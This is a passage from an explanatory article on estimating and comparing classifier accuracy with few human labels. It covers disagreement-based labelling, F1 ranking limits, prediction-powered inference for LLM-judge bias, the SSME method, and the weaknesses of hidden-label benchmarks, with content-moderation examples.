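Choosing between two systems can take far fewer labels, because cases on which they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. The majority vote and the classifier disagree on only 110 of the platform's 1,000 posts. Labelling those 110 would show that the vote was more accurate on this batch, with 56 of them correct to the classifier's 54.

Suppose the operator can label 100 posts from a much larger batch. If they label 100 randomly chosen disagreements, they can estimate the difference in accuracy between the two systems with a standard error of 1.1 points. If they instead label 100 posts chosen at random from the whole batch, the standard error would be 3.3 points, since only about 11 of those posts would be disagreements. They would need about 900 random posts to match the first method. However, labelling only disagreements can't show whether either system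 is good, since both could be wrong on every post where they agree.

The shortcut also works only for accuracy. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give a small counterexample for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Two classifiers classify ten items, four of which are positive. Both predict that the same three items are positive and the same four are negative. On the other three, the first predicts positive and the second negative, and only one is actually positive. The second classifier is therefore more accurate, whatever the true labels of the other seven.

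Which classifier has the higher F1 depends on where the remaining three positives are. If they are among the items that both classifiers labelled negative, the first classifier scores 0.20 and the second scores 0. If they are the items that both labelled positive, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.86.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate the full range of F1 differences between two classifiers that the missing labels allow. The operator stops labelling once one classifier is certain to score within a chosen tolerance of the better one. Across 3,200 pairs of classifiers, each compared on 500 cases, a tolerance of 0.01 needed 75 labels on average, about 55 of them for cases where the classifiers disagreed. Identifying the exact winner or a tie needed 121. The guarantee covers only the 500 cases compared and assumes the labels are correct.

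Choosing a classifier for routing is harder for operators, because two classifiers can give identical answers with different confidence. Suppose both clear the same two posts, one of which is a violation, but one classifier is more confident about the first post and the other about the second. The classifier that is less confident in clearing the violation is better for routing, and operators can identify it only by getting labels for these posts, on which the classifiers agree.

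Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared classifiers on nine datasets, both on accuracy and on a measure that penalises errors more when the classifier is confident. Labelling the cases where the classifiers disagreed settled all 108 accuracy comparisons but none of the confidence-based ones. Even when the most useful labels were picked in hindsight, the confidence-based comparisons required labels for 56% to 57% of the cases on average. Fewer labels are needed if a slightly worse classifier is acceptable. In ten comparisons of image classifiers, finding the exact winner took between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels, while finding one that scored almost as well took 50% to 67%.

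### Correcting a model's judgments with a few labels

An operator can also ask a language model to check every answer, but its verdicts may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small labelled sample to measure and remove the average bias. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the method is needed because there are too few human labels to give a precise estimate on their own, and the more plentiful model verdicts are biased.

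Let f be the model's verdict on a case, and let Y be the expert's. With N cases that only the model has judged and n cases that both have judged, the estimate is

(average of f over the N cases) + (average of Y − f over the n cases).

Suppose a language model checks 10,000 of the classifier's answers and marks 94% of them correct. On a random audit sample of 400 other answers, the model marks 93% correct, but the experts find that 90% are. The model overestimates accuracy by three percentage points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 94% − 3% = 91%.

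The correction works even if the judging model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, because the experts' labels show how often the judging model wrongly approves an answer. This is the main advantage over label-free methods, where shared mistakes look like correct answers. The correction requires that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same kind as the rest, and that the judging model has not learned from their labels.

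How much the method saves depends on how closely the model follows the experts. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

If the model and the experts disagree on 5% of the audited answers, the standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the 400 labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take about 700 labels. But if they disagree on more than about 9%, the basic formula gives a less precise estimate than the labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the model's verdicts a weight, which can fall to zero when the verdicts aren't useful.

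### Using the scores of several classifiers

Prediction-powered inference estimates the model's errors from the labelled cases alone. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents *semi-supervised model evaluation* (SSME), which also uses the unlabelled cases. SSME requires scores from several classifiers on every case and true labels for a few.

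SSME estimates the joint distribution of the classifiers' scores within each true class. Like Dawid–Skene, it uses the EM algorithm to estimate the probability that each unlabelled case belongs to each class, but it keeps labelled cases fixed at their true class.

It then draws labels for the unlabelled cases from the final probabilities, evaluates each classifier against them, and averages the results over many draws. The average estimates accuracy, calibration or any other measure that compares scores with true labels.

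The joint distributions can take almost any shape, so SSME doesn't have to assume that the classifiers err independently. The labelled cases help it match each group of scores with the right class, which avoids the solutions with swapped classes that label-free methods allow.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME in four domains: hospital records, toxic comments, properties of molecules, and text classification. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, its accuracy estimates for yes-or-no tasks were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest competing method. Averaged over tasks and four measures of performance, its error was 5.1 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone. The next-best method reduced the error by a factor of 2.4. (The abstract presents 2.4 as SSME's advantage over that method, but the main text implies an advantage of about 2.)

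The benefit shrinks as the number of labels grows. SSME was 5.6 times better than labels alone with 20 labels, 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100. For classifiers based on language models, it was 2.3 times better on average. SSME also reduced the error for subgroups of patients, where labels are especially scarce, by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 by race and 2.4 by age.

The results are impressive for so few labels, but SSME lacks the protection against shared mistakes that prediction-powered inference has. Suppose 3% of posts contain an insult that one community uses in a friendly way, and every classifier scores these posts near 0.95. Real violations get the same scores, so SSME will count the classifiers' mistakes as correct answers. A few labels could reveal the problem, but 20 random labels have a 54% chance of including none of these posts. Even if one is included,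 the 1,000 unlabelled cases can outweigh it.

Shanmugam and colleagues prove that the error falls with more unlabelled data, and with more classifiers if they add enough information. The proof covers a simplified setting in which the scores are independent within each class, so the evidence that SSME copes with related errors comes from the experiments.

### Testing a method on hidden labels

In nearly all experiments on label-free methods, researchers take a dataset with known answers, hide the answers from the method, and then use them to score its output. An early example is *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), which estimated classifiers' accuracy from their agreement and from logical rules, such as that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. On four datasets, the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy. Shanmugam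 and colleagues likewise checked SSME against thousands of withheld labels.

Such a test shows that the method works on that dataset. The result applies to an operator's own cases only if the raters have similar accuracies there and their errors are related in a similar way. When B and the classifier shared errors, the three-rater formula overestimated the classifier's accuracy by nine points, although neither rater had become less accurate. A benchmark with independent errors would not have revealed this problem, even if the formula's estimates on it had been perfect.

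The mix of cases has to be similar too. The first version of Shanmugam and colleagues' paper cites a 2022 result by Garg and others that nobody can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data without assuming something about how that data differs from the labelled data. Benchmarks probably differ systematically from other data, because researchers prefer cases with trustworthy labels, and those may be easier than the cases for which an operator wants a label-free method.

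The hidden labels must also measure what the operator wants to know. In the toxic-comment dataset that Shanmugam and colleagues used, human annotators decided what counted as toxic, so "accuracy" there means agreement with those annotators. If the operator wants to know whether posts break a rule, a method could do well on this benchmark and still repeat the annotators' mistakes. Language models may also have seen a public benchmark's answers during training, in which case they will make fewer errors on it than on new posts.

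A hidden-label test is even weaker when the raters are simulated. PLACO and L2CU were tested with simulated people, and Yin and colleagues used simulated specialists, all with errors that followed the pattern each method assumes. A test on real judgments can expose a bad assumption, as Pepe and Janes showed with the three hearing tests.

An operator can check whether a benchmark result carries over by having all the raters judge the posts in an audit sample. In a sample of 384 posts, B and the classifier should both be wrong on about 12 if their errors are independent, and on about 27 if they share errors as in the example. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so the operator can use the same labels to measure the system's accuracy and to test the assumption behind the label-free estimate.
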